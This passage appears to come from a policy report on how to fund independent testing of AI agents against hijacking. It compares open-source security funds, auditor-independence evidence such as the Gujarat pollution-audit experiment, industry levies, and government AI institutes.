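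After that the total hardly grew. Silicon UK's *Linux Foundation’s CII Continues To Fund Open-Source Security Efforts* (2015) puts it at roughly $5.5 million, committed over three years, and lists 15 companies among the backers. That comes to about $1.8 million a year. Some of the richest companies in the world had just learned that they depended on volunteers, and they gave an average of about $122,000 each per year, less than the cost of one engineer.

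OpenSSL now manages without donations. The OpenSSL Corporation (2026) reports that it employs 21 people, that all its revenue comes from support contracts with companies that use the software, and that 86% of its customers renewed in 2025. A body that tests AI agents could not easily copy this, because the companies with the most reason to buy its help would be the developers whose agents it scores. Selling to them would bring back the auditee-pays model.

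### Dues and board seats at OpenSSF

In 2020 the Linux Foundation started a successor to the Initiative, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which charges its members dues. Premier members pay $250,000 a year, or $270,000 if they are new to the Linux Foundation. General members pay from $5,000 for a company with fewer than 100 employees to $50,000 for one with 5,000 or more. Universities, governments and non-profit foundations can join for free.

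Each premier member gets a seat on the governing board, which manages the foundation. General members elect one representative for every ten companies, up to three representatives. OpenSSF's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists 20 board members, 15 of them from premier companies, and Mark Russinovich of Microsoft as chair. Microsoft owns GitHub and IBM owns Red Hat, so these two corporate groups hold four of the seats.

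At current rates, the 15 premier members would together pay about $4 million a year in dues. The other 102 members could add at most $5 million, but probably add much less, because only the largest companies pay the top rate. OpenSSF spends part of its money on courses, events and policy work. Its technical council, which chooses projects to support, awarded $663,248 to 14 projects in 2025. This was up from $100,000 for five projects the year before, but less than three premier members pay in annual dues.

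Dues are easier to plan around than donations because members expect a bill each year. Dues also buy influence, since premier members can appoint someone to every board committee, including the one that handles the budget.

### Alpha-Omega and its few large donors

Alpha-Omega, another Linux Foundation project, makes larger grants with money from fewer companies. Google and Microsoft started it with $5 million in February 2022, two months after Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging program used on servers worldwide, was discovered. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, joined later. Alpha-Omega (2024) describes itself as a directed fund with these three companies as its stakeholders, and says this arrangement helps it make decisions quickly.

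By March 2026, Alpha-Omega had made over 70 grants worth more than $20 million, or about $5 million a year and somewhat less than $300,000 a grant. Figures for single years are less certain. *Alpha Omega 2024 Annual Report* gives nearly $4.5 million in grants for 2024, while a revised version of the same post gives nearly $6 million (Alpha-Omega, 2025). For 2025, OpenSSF reports $5.8 million invested in 14 critical projects. Most of that probably came from Alpha-Omega, since the total is almost nine times what OpenSSF's own council awarded.

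People often complain that grants pay for new projects and neglect upkeep. Alpha-Omega is a partial exception because it has funded routine maintenance, which is a good use of a grant. Node.js, which runs a large share of the world's web servers, was among the first projects it supported in 2022 and still had its support in 2025. The OpenJS Foundation, which looks after Node.js, used the 2025 money to respond to vulnerabilities, automate releases, improve documentation and help more than ten smaller projects. According to Alpha-Omega's *Quarterly Report Q3 2025* (2025), the Eclipse Foundation fixed a vulnerability that year in a site that distributes add-ons for programmers, and the operating system FreeBSD prepared to move to a newer version of OpenSSL.

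The largest sum came in March 2026, when the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million from Anthropic, AWS, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, for Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF to manage. AWS gave $2.5 million, a fifth of the total, which would fit an equal split among the five corporate groups these donors belong to. The announcement did not include the others' shares or how many years the money should last.

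This time the emergency was a flood of AI-written bug reports, and some of the donors sell the models that make such reports easy to produce. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux kernel developer, welcomed OpenSSF's help for maintainers but warned that "grant funding alone" would not solve the problem.

Heartbleed, Log4Shell and the flood of AI reports each brought in money within months. Anyone who wants a permanent fund for testing agents should therefore have a charter and budget ready before the first serious accident, and ask for multi-year commitments while people are still worried. The Core Infrastructure Initiative got three-year commitments, but funding at that level would cover only 15% of the example budget for testing 30 agents.

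### Public money in Germany and the EU

Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency uses public money to support open-source software that many people depend on. *KDE Receives Over €1M from Sovereign Tech Fund for Software Development* (Nestor, 2026) reports that the agency's fund has provided over €24.6 million to more than 60 projects around the world, an average of about €410,000 each. If that total is up to date, the fund has paid out roughly €7 million a year since it began in late 2022. That would make one government's fund slightly larger than Alpha-Omega, which some of the biggest technology companies back.

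The Sovereign Tech Agency also runs a fellowship that pays maintainers, community managers and technical writers to continue their existing work. It is harder to say how much good the money does. The agency has published a toolkit for measuring the effects of public funding on open-source software, which is a sensible first step, but the toolkit doesn't itself show what the funding has achieved.

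Campaigners want the EU to copy the German model on a larger scale. A feasibility study in July 2025 proposed a European fund of at least €350 million over seven years for maintenance and security. GitHub helped pay for the study and would benefit if governments paid to maintain the software it hosts. The need still seems real. Tech.eu's *Chronic underfunding of open source software poses strategic risk* (2025) cites a survey of over 500 maintainers in which a third were unpaid.

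The fund was still a proposal in May 2026, when supporters repeated the request in OpenForum Europe's *EU Sovereign Tech Fund Public Support Letter* (2026). In June the European Commission published an open-source strategy. It isn't a law, but it comes with €2 billion for open source over seven years, according to dri.es' *Europe turns to Open Source for independence*. The Free Software Foundation Europe, a campaign group, welcomed the strategy but argued in its *EU Tech Sovereignty* (2026) that the strategy's success would depend on binding rules and long-term funding.

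That caution is reasonable, because public programmes end too. The European Commission says the current projects of Next Generation Internet, an EU programme that has funded many open-source projects, will finish by 2027. A government fund doesn't need a disaster to persuade donors, but it still depends on being included in the next budget.

### What two charities' accounts show

The Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), a US non-profit, runs Let's Encrypt, which gives websites the digital certificates they need for encryption. Let's Encrypt serves 762 million websites. In 2024 it cost about $3.6 million to run, less than one cent for each site it then served. The certificates are free, so ISRG relies on sponsors, grants and donations.

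The Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), which hires security firms to audit open-source projects, is much smaller. Derek Zimmer had the idea for it after Heartbleed. According to OSTIF's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), ten funding bodies paid for its work in 2025, and 49 projects received a security review. The auditors found 231 problems that affected security, and the projects fixed all 50 that OSTIF rated medium severity or worse.

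Both organisations file public tax returns. ISRG's figures come from ProPublica's *Internet Security Research Group* and OSTIF's from Siviq's *Open Source Technology Improvement Fund Inc*. Reserves are net assets, or what the organisation owns minus what it owes, at the end of the year. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Year | ISRG income | ISRG reserves | OSTIF income | OSTIF reserves |
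|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 3.58 | 1.01 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| 2019 | 3.82 | 1.47 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| 2020 | 5.72 | 3.08 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 2021 | 6.56 | 4.45 | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| 2022 | 8.08 | 5.94 | 1.31 | 0.36 |
| 2023 | 5.16 | 3.39 | 1.75 | 0.25 |
| 2024 | 9.56 | 5.11 | 1.68 | 0.06 |

OSTIF's income halved in 2019, and by the end of 2020 it had $22,665 left. It recovered and grew quickly, but its reserves did not keep up. At the end of 2024 it had $62,284, enough for about 12 days of spending. In 2025 it had its best year so far, with income of $2.7 million, and ended the year with enough to cover about two months of spending. After ten years, its directors still write that they hope to "grow into a sustained organization".

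OSTIF survived partly because it can cut its spending when money is short. About three-quarters of its 2025 spending went to outsiders as grants, so it can order fewer audits. A programme that tests agents would have less room to cut, since salaries and containment make up 60% of the worked budget.

ISRG also had a bad year in 2023, when its income fell by 36% and its spending rose to $7.8 million, leaving a deficit of $2.7 million. But it had started the year with $5.9 million in reserve, enough for about nine months' spending, and its income rose by 85% the following year.

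If funding for the $12 million testing programme fell by the same proportion, the programme would lose about $4.4 million. Without a reserve, it would have to cancel nearly all its prizes and test runs to keep its staff, leaving them with very little work. The six-month reserve for salaries and containment, about $3.6 million, would cover most of the gap for one year.

### Are many payers steadier than a few?

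These accounts give little support to the idea, suggested by the earlier example of ten independent funders, that income should become steadier as the number of payers grows. ISRG had 94 organisations as sponsors and funders (ISRG, 2020), and three years later it lost 36% of this funding at once. If all 94 had given the same amount and each had an independent 10% chance of leaving in a given year, the chance of such a loss would have been less than one in a billion.

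Part of the fall may reflect timing, because a charity can count a large grant as income in the year a donor promises it, even if it spends the money over several years. ISRG's income averaged $7.4 million across 2023 and 2024, only 9% below its 2022 income. Some sponsors may also have cut back.

ISRG's donors also give very unequal amounts. US charities have to show that they depend on the general public, and the calculation excludes anything a private donor gives above 2% of the charity's total support over five years. For ISRG, that limit was about $700,000. Siviq's *Internet Security Research Group* shows $34.8 million in gifts from 2020 to 2024, of which $25.9 million counted as public support. The other $8.9 million was the portion of large donors' gifts above the limit.

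Each of those donors also gave the first $700,000, so together they supplied at least 28% of all gifts. If there were five of them, their share would be 36%. The true concentration could be higher, because large gifts from governments and other public charities count in full. Although ISRG has thousands of donors, a few large ones can still determine whether it has a good or bad fundraising year.

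ISRG has several kinds of income. In the first ten months of 2025, 40% came from sponsorships, 24% from grants, 23% from other contributions and 9% from a paid privacy service, with the rest from interest and dividends (ISRG, 2025). This mix probably protects ISRG better than its number of sponsors does, because a company and a government fund are less likely to cut their spending for the same reason than two companies are.

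OSTIF's tax return doesn't show its donors' names or how much each gave. If its ten funders had given equal amounts in 2025, each would have provided about $273,000. That is more than four times what OSTIF had in the bank at the start of that year, so a single late payment could have been a serious problem.

Alpha-Omega seems to have had the fewest problems of all, even though it had only three main donors for most of its life. But four years is a short time, and none of the three has withdrawn yet. The Core Infrastructure Initiative had at least 15 backers but did not grow.

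Open Source Collective is a non-profit that passes on money from many contributors to thousands of small projects. Its *2024/25 Board Report and Strategic Update* shows that payouts rose by 20% in 2024, to $9.7 million. But it also shows that the non-profit paid out nearly 80% of incoming money that year, compared with 44% in 2021, so payouts can rise even when contributions don't. The increase therefore doesn't show that small payers are steadier. They may be, but a fund for agent testing shouldn't count on them in place of savings.

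### When members' own products are under test

If the five corporate groups behind the March 2026 grants set up a foundation to test AI agents and each paid $2.5 million a year, they would cover the worked budget with about $450,000 to spare. AI developers have already pooled money for safety research in the AI Safety Fund, so the idea is plausible.

But all five sell AI models or agents. Microsoft loses nothing when Alpha-Omega pays someone to find a bug in Node.js, and probably gains, because its customers use Node.js. But it could lose customers if a foundation it funds gave its agent the worst score among 30 agents. If one of the five left after a bad result, income would fall to $10 million, and the programme would have to cut its prizes and test runs by more than 40% or use its savings.

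In the example of ten funders, the quality of the foundation's work played no part in any funder's decision to leave. But an agent-testing foundation would give its members a reason to leave whenever it did its job well. Members could influence the staff without threatening to leave, because the staff would know who paid their salaries.

A board of members could also slant the choice of tests just as a single developer could. It could approve a longer delay before publication or put off testing a new type of agent until the following year, and each decision might look like ordinary good management.

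Open-source foundations don't avoid this conflict completely. OpenSSF publishes counts of malicious packages in the online libraries where programmers download code. It lists 66,000 in npm and 10,000 in PyPI. GitHub, a premier member of OpenSSF, owns npm, while a non-profit runs PyPI. npm is much bigger, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well GitHub manages it. Still, OpenSSF published a number that a board member might have preferred to leave out. Companies may tolerate some embarrassment, especially when the figures describe attackers rather than their own mistakes.

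ISRG has stricter rules. Under its gift policy, it declines any contribution that could compromise its independence, and only four of its ten directors work for technology companies. An agent-testing foundation that applied the same policy strictly might have to refuse money from the agents' developers, its most likely donors.

Without them, the foundation would need 49 members paying $250,000 each to cover the $12 million budget. OpenSSF has 15 members at that level after five years, and several of them sell AI agents. But its board also includes JPMorgan Chase, Morgan Stanley and Capital One, banks that are more likely to buy agents than to sell them. Fifteen members like these would pay $3.75 million a year, about half of what the programme needs for salaries and containment.

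Public grants don't have this conflict, but they may not cover the whole programme. An average grant from the German fund would pay for roughly one agent's tests for one year. The proposed European fund could pay for the entire programme several times over, but it is meant for maintaining open-source software, and most agents are closed products.

The imitation workplaces are a better fit for grant funding. If the programme published them under an open-source licence, other testers could use them, and a fund for open-source infrastructure might pay to maintain them. The eight people who build and update them would cost $2 million a year. If a grant covered that, a developer could not cut the team's funding by withdrawing a donation after a bad score.

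## Can AI developers be charged without choosing their own testers?

A foundation that relies on donations from AI developers risks losing that money when it publishes a bad score. A levy would remove that risk because the law would require every firm of a given kind to pay it, whatever its score.

It makes sense to charge developers because they profit from the agents and decide how much to spend on security. If a hijacked agent sends a clinic's records to a stranger, the patients suffer most of the harm. A levy would make the companies that create this risk pay for testing that looks for it. They would probably pass some of the cost on to customers, which seems fair because customers use the results too.

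A levy would also deal with free riding, because none of the eight developers in the earlier example could leave the cost to the other seven.

The difficulty is that companies that pay for an examination usually choose the examiner as well.

### When companies hire their own examiners

An appendix to *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that under this auditee-pays model, auditors who compete for contracts from the companies they examine may slip into "rubber stamping", as it says financial auditors did before the 2008 crisis. This can happen without dishonesty, because people can favour a client without noticing. AI testers have a further reason to go easy on developers, because they need access to the next model and the developer decides who gets it.

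The energy company Enron is the best-known example. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, write that its auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and ignored signs of fraud. Enron's collapse wiped out thousands of jobs and pensions.

Credit ratings provide more systematic evidence. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by investors and the other by the companies themselves. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

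Philanthropists and AI companies provide most of the money for independent AI assessment. The appendix lists several alternatives. Insurers could pay, a regulator could run a pool, businesses that use AI in high-stakes work could contribute, or an independent body could collect an industry-wide levy. The appendix describes insurers and regulators as especially promising because they have more reason to want accurate results. But it recommends none of these arrangements, because few studies have tested them.

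### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best direct evidence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant used to hire and pay its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure the pollution and report to the state regulator.

The scheme barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their licences. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while proper measurements at a textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors therefore can't have taken all the readings they reported.

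Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment involving 473 plants. They chose about half of the plants at random and changed the audits there in four ways:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings.
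4. In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants kept the old system, and their audits were unreliable. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for fine particles in boiler smoke, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings for this pollutant fell just below the limit, where a false reading is less likely to attract attention. Across all pollutants, in 29% of cases auditors falsely reported that a plant was within the limit.

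The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much pollution readings varied). *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the research network behind the experiment, puts the drop in pollution at 28%.

Almost all the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator often threatened to close plants that were more than ten times over the limit, or cut off their electricity, but rarely did so to plants slightly over. Accurate scores for AI agents may have a similar effect, with developers fixing only the weaknesses that drive away customers or bring penalties.

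### What the experiment can and cannot show

Duflo and colleagues chose the plants at random, so they can attribute the improvement to the package of changes as a whole. Better auditors joining the new system cannot explain the improvement, because some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one.

The experiment cannot show how much each change contributed, because the treated plants received them together. The accuracy bonus is a partial exception because it started a year later. Reported pollution at the treated plants jumped when the bonus began, while reports from the other plants stayed flat. This suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers did not test it separately by giving it to only some auditors.

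Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, they would look for lenient ones, and without repeat visits, an auditor could keep the higher fee and go on inventing readings. That seems right, so a central pool for AI testing might achieve little by itself.

The pool also contained money the researchers had raised, so the polluters paid nothing into it. Gujarat's permanent scheme is closer to a levy. Since 2015, software has assigned auditors at random and plants have paid a fixed fee, according to J-PAL. 3ie, a non-profit that supported the experiment, says academic auditors recheck the work. The experiment did not test this scheme, but the scheme shows that a government can make companies pay for audits without letting them choose the auditor.

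Gujarat also had unusual political conditions. According to 3ie, courts were already supervising pollution control, citizens were campaigning for cleaner industry, and both the plants and the auditors agreed that the old system was failing. AI developers may be less willing to admit that their own testing is failing.

A reform in Italy introduced random assignment without Gujarat's changes to auditors' pay. Mayors used to choose the auditors who checked their town's budget. Between 2012 and 2015, each town switched to a random draw when its auditors' terms ended. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) compared towns that switched early with those that had not yet switched.

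Before the reform, 31% of auditors lived in the town they audited and 57% were serving a second term. Both shares then fell to about 1%. Towns increased their debt repayments by 9% and their budget surpluses by 8%, mainly by collecting more property tax. The study measured the towns' finances rather than the honesty of the audits, but the results suggest that auditors were stricter when they didn't depend on the mayor. This supports taking the choice of auditor away from the people being audited.

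The largest cities disliked the new system, and in 2019 they won back the right to choose the heads of their audit committees. Large AI developers would have similar reasons to lobby for a say in who tests them.

### Random testers for AI agents

A testing programme could copy much of the Gujarat system by assigning a testing firm to each agent at random and paying a second firm to repeat 20% of the runs. At $0.50 a run, the repeats would add $720,000 a year to the $12 million budget. The second firm could replay the first firm's attacks exactly, but would have to do so before the developer updated the agent.

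Finding enough testers would be harder. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that only a few hundred people worldwide work full time on independent safety evaluation of the most advanced AI, and many of them specialise in other risks. If only three firms could attack agents well, random assignment would still stop a developer from picking the most lenient. But each firm would do about a third of a developer's tests, so the firm and the developer could still become close.

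### A fund paid for by AI companies

Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. An independent non-profit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. It would set minimum standards for assessors, such as experience in red teaming, and rotate those who worked with only one company. Rotation didn't prevent false reports in Gujarat, but the plants there could choose their next auditor, which AI companies couldn't do under this proposal.

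Their model is TÜV, the group of German organisations that inspect cars, machines and medical devices. It began after a boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, killing one person. More than 20 business owners then set up an association to inspect and insure boilers. They had a strong interest in this because a faulty boiler could destroy its owner's business, whereas an AI developer has less to fear when its agent leaks a clinic's records.

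Koivula and Tlaie suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which is money spent on long-lasting assets such as data centres. In July 2025 they calculated that this would be about $10 million to $50 million per company, roughly what the largest US companies pay for financial audits.

The charge would rise with spending. Suppose Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spend the amounts below in one year. The last column divides the programme's $12 million cost among them in proportion to their spending.

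| Company | Assumed capital spending in one year | Charge at 0.05% | Share of a $12 million programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | $110 million | $3.57 million |
| Alphabet | $205 billion | $102.5 million | $3.32 million |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | $85 million | $2.76 million |
| Meta | $145 billion | $72.5 million | $2.35 million |
| **Total** | **$740 billion** | **$370 million** | **$12 million** |

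On these assumptions, the four companies could easily afford the programme, which would cost about 0.0016% of their capital spending, or $16 for every $1 million. If each run cost $5, the programme would cost $44.5 million a year, or 0.006% of that spending.

At 0.05%, the fund would raise $370 million, about 31 times what the programme needs. That isn't necessarily too much, because Koivula and Tlaie want the fund to pay for many kinds of independent assessment. But if it paid only for agent testing, a lower rate would be easier to defend.

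Capital spending is a poor basis for the charge, though. The table includes all capital spending, even on Amazon's warehouses, while Koivula and Tlaie would count only spending on general-purpose AI. The table also leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the most important developers. Both rent much of their computing power, so a charge on data centres would often fall on their suppliers. Two developers with equally popular agents could owe very different amounts because one built its data centres and the other rented them.

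### Can the AI Safety Fund do the job?

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, already has an AI Safety Fund that pays for safety research. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Forum bring together the new fund's first members and provide its first money, perhaps by expanding the AI Safety Fund.

The AI Safety Fund has two useful features. Both companies and philanthropists contribute to it, and a separate organisation, the Meridian Institute, ran it at first. Outside management can also reduce legal risk, because competition authorities may object when rivals pool money and make decisions together.

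The AI Safety Fund is weak evidence that competitors would keep contributing after a bad score, because a grant for a new testing method could help every member of the Forum. Koivula and Tlaie's larger fund would have the same weakness a foundation has if contributions were voluntary.

### Charging by revenue

A tax on revenue would reach developers that rent their computers. In Fast Company Middle East's *We need a better way to find AI's dangerous flaws*, the researchers Louisa Bartolo, Dominique Carlon and Noah Giansiracusa suggest taxing revenue from AI products to help pay for government-sponsored red teaming. Larger companies would pay a higher rate so that the cost didn't keep start-ups out of the market. The researchers also want developers to publish all red-teaming results for products already on sale, which would let small companies learn from tests that larger ones paid for.

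Here is an invented example. Three developers each earn $20 billion a year from AI, five earn $1 billion each, and dozens of start-ups earn less than $500 million. The law exempts the first $500 million and charges 0.02% on the rest:

| Type of developer | AI revenue each | Payment each | Total raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three large | $20 billion | $3.9 million | $11.7 million |
| Five medium-sized | $1 billion | $100,000 | $0.5 million |
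| Start-ups | under $500 million | 0 | 0 |

The $12.2 million total would be just enough to cover the programme. The large developers would pay almost 0.02% of their revenue and the medium-sized ones 0.01%. Because the charge applies only to revenue above $500 million, a company that grows slightly past that point would owe almost nothing. A flat charge for each agent would be about $400,000, which could be a serious expense for a start-up with a single product.

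AI revenue can be hard to measure. A company that adds an agent to its office software without raising the price could say that the agent earns nothing. Basing the charge on total revenue would prevent this, but Amazon would then also pay on sales unrelated to AI, such as lawnmowers. At such low rates, a rough measure is probably good enough, especially if it avoids years of argument about accounting.

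A revenue charge would not reward a developer for making its agent safer, since companies with the same revenue would pay the same amount. Charging developers more for bad scores would make every score grounds for a tax dispute and give developers even more reason to fight the testers. It is better to let customers respond to the scores and to keep the charge separate.

### Fees that US regulators already collect

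The United States already makes companies pay for the supervision of their auditors. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit public companies. Each year the board sets a fee that cannot exceed its expenses and divides it among public companies and firms that trade shares for clients, according to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC)'s *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026). The SEC, which regulates financial markets, must approve both the budget and the fee.

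The fee for 2026 is $306 million, of which public companies pay $280.3 million, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget with Major Cuts to Spending*. That is 25 times what the agent-testing programme would cost.

Under the PCAOB, companies still hire and pay their own auditors. The fee funds inspections of those auditors, which are closer to Gujarat's repeat visits than to its random assignment. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. Such a body could catch careless testers, but a developer could still look for the most lenient firm that passed inspection.

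Drug companies pay the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) more directly. Under a 1992 law, the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, a company pays a fee when it applies to sell a new drug. The FDA uses the money to employ reviewers, and the company can't choose its reviewers or get a refund if they reject the drug. Small companies can ask the FDA to waive the fee on their first application. These terms would suit AI testing.

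Even so, the companies that pay have some influence. The FDA promises to meet deadlines for its reviews, and it negotiates those deadlines with the industry before Congress renews the user-fee law every five years. An agent-testing body could similarly end up negotiating with developers over how quickly to test a new product or how long to delay publishing a weakness.

Drug companies also have a reason to support the fee. They can't sell a new drug until the FDA approves it, so they benefit when the agency has enough reviewers. AI developers lack this reason because they can sell an agent without a score, and a developer that expects a low score would prefer the testers to be short of staff.

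### How a levy can shrink

A legal right to collect money doesn't guarantee a body a particular amount. The PCAOB's fee fell by almost a fifth in 2026, from $375.9 million in 2025. Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move* links the cuts to pressure from the SEC and reports that the board expected to lose 47 of its 864 staff during the year.

Some of the savings may be reasonable. The PCAOB chair's pay fell by 52%, to about $323,000, and the whole budget fell by 9.4%, much less than the fee did. But the reductions also reflect a political view of the fee. King & Spalding's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget* (2026) quotes the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, saying that the fee "functions as a tax" on public companies. AI developers could make the same argument against a levy.

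Federal budget rules can also delay the spending of money collected from companies. A 2011 law imposes automatic spending cuts on many US public bodies, and the White House budget office applies it to the PCAOB. The board must set aside $20.6 million in 2026, or 5.7% of its budget. It can use that money the following year, as it could with the $22.8 million it set aside in 2025. At the same rate, the testing programme would go without about $690,000 in its first year, more than the cost of two prize rounds.

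The law should therefore set the rate of a levy for agent testing, and the testing body should be free to save what it doesn't spend. Legislators could still change the rate, but they would have to do so openly, and the testers would have a reserve in the meantime.

### Who pays under the EU and Illinois rules?

Two sets of rules already push AI developers towards outside examination, but neither creates a common fund for it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers that sign it to undergo independent external evaluations, including after a model has gone on sale. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that the duty applies only if the developer can find qualified evaluators. Because the developer must arrange the evaluation, it presumably chooses and pays the evaluator in most cases.

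Signing is voluntary, but the EU presumes that a company following the code complies with its AI Act, which has persuaded many developers to sign. As of January 2026, Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed, so the code's evaluation duty did not cover some widely used models.

Illinois went further in July 2026 with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). From 2028, a developer of the most advanced models must hire an independent auditor every year if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million. It must publish a summary and a redacted version of the auditor's report within 30 days. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) points out that neither California nor New York requires such audits.

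The developer still chooses and pays the auditor. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, which describes the bill before the governor signed it, explains that the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer except payment for the audit, and that this payment cannot depend on the results. The developer therefore cannot pay a bonus for a good report, but the auditor may still hope for another contract. Suppose an auditor charges $500,000 a year and expects to keep the client for five years. If the developer replaces it after a critical first report, the auditor loses $2 million in future fees.

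The audits will also leave most agent testing undone. They check whether a developer has complied with the act, which deals with catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). An agent that leaks one clinic's records falls far below that threshold. A developer could pass its audit and still sell an agent that obeys instructions hidden in an email.

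The act's fee provision may be more useful. It lets a state agency divide the cost of administering the act among the large developers, and Cooley reports that New York's law also makes them contribute. Two states can therefore already charge large AI developers for supervision. The fees pay only for administering the laws, so a state would probably have to change its law to fund testing, but it would already have a list of developers to charge and a way to bill them.

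### Influence without a cheque to withdraw

Critics can argue that a levy would replace dependence on donations with regulatory capture, in which an industry controls the body meant to supervise it. Developers would know more about agents than most officials, and hiring lobbyists could cost them much less than a bad score might. The FDA's negotiations and the Italian cities' partial victory show that payers can influence a system even when payment is mandatory.

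The objection is a good reason to limit what developers can negotiate, but voluntary funding is worse than a levy. A donor can privately cancel its next payment after a low score, while a company that owes a levy has to persuade legislators or regulators to change the rules, which takes longer and is easier for outsiders to notice. Assigning testing firms at random would also help, because a developer gains little from winning over one firm if another may test its next version.

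The law also needs penalties large enough to make developers pay. Fines under the Illinois act reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Amazon's share of the programme in the capital-spending illustration would be $3.57 million, so either fine would be cheaper than the levy if paying it released the company from the levy. The law should make the company pay both.

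### Developers who do not pay

Some developers will be hard or impossible to charge. A company may earn nothing from an open-weight model it releases, and a foreign developer may have no office or staff in the country that collects the levy. Companies that do pay could reasonably complain that they were funding tests of their rivals' products.

Charging the company that sells the finished agent would solve part of the problem. HubSpot, for example, would pay on its sales of Breeze agents whether it built them on OpenAI's models or on a free model from China. The law could charge foreign companies on their sales to local customers, as many countries already do with sales taxes on digital services. A state such as Illinois might struggle to collect from a company in Shanghai, so a national levy would work better.

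That leaves free agents that nobody sells. The programme should test the most widely used ones anyway, because their users face the same attacks and buyers need the comparison. Testers can run an open-weight model on their own machines without the developer's permission. Each agent needs 240,000 runs a year, which would cost $7,200 if each run cost three cents. The staff would still need imitation workplaces, but they could reuse many of those built for paying companies' agents.

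## Could government AI institutes pay for the testing or run it?

A government could pay for the programme out of ordinary taxes. This would reduce free riding more than a levy on developers would, because everyone who benefits from safer agents would contribute, including the clinics that use them and the patients whose records they handle. The $12 million annual budget comes to roughly nine cents a year for each of about 130 million American households.

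Several governments already have institutes that test AI, and one of these institutes could run the programme. Its money and skill would matter less than what it was allowed to test and publish.

### The public bodies that already test AI

AISI in Britain and CAISI in the United States both test advanced models, often before release, and rely largely on developers' cooperation for access. In May 2026, leading US companies agreed to submit models before release, according to *US to evaluate upcoming models*. The administration did not disclose the terms. CAISI also oversees a task force, Testing Risks of AI for National Security, which examines risks to cybersecurity and from biological and chemical weapons.

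A hijacked agent that books clinic appointments might count as a cybersecurity risk, but a task force worried about chemical weapons is unlikely to make such agents its top priority.

CAISI publishes some of its work. In a June 2026 letter, Senator Ted Budd praises it for publicly comparing leading Chinese models with American ones and for publishing research on security vulnerabilities (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). Comparisons between two American agents would be just as useful to buyers, but a government that wants its own country's companies to win has less reason to publish them.

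The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has a stronger legal position. Under the AI Act, it can demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, and the Commission can fine a developer that refuses. That power applies to models, so the Office could examine the OpenAI model behind HubSpot's Breeze agents, but national authorities would usually oversee whatever HubSpot had added.

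These bodies also work together through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the network's July meeting in Seoul, which coincided with its first guidance for outside evaluators. The network plans further guidance, particularly on agents.

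Some members also published their own advice. Singapore's institute wrote about testing a whole AI system instead of just the model inside it, which is the kind of testing a buyer of agents needs. France's institute recommended that evaluators who are short of money start with light tests and look more closely where they find something.

The French advice would suit a government that could afford only part of the programme. Running each scenario ten times instead of 100 would cost $360,000 a year for all 30 agents, at 50 cents a run. An attack that works 20% of the time has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, but rarer failures would usually go unnoticed, so a clean result would rule out only the worst weaknesses.

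The network's ten members could also share the cost. If they split the $12 million equally, each would pay $1.2 million a year, and a budget dispute in one country would threaten only a tenth of the money. In practice, Kenya would presumably pay less than the United States. This would be a new role for the network, which has so far worked on methods.

### Running tests, buying them or paying for tools

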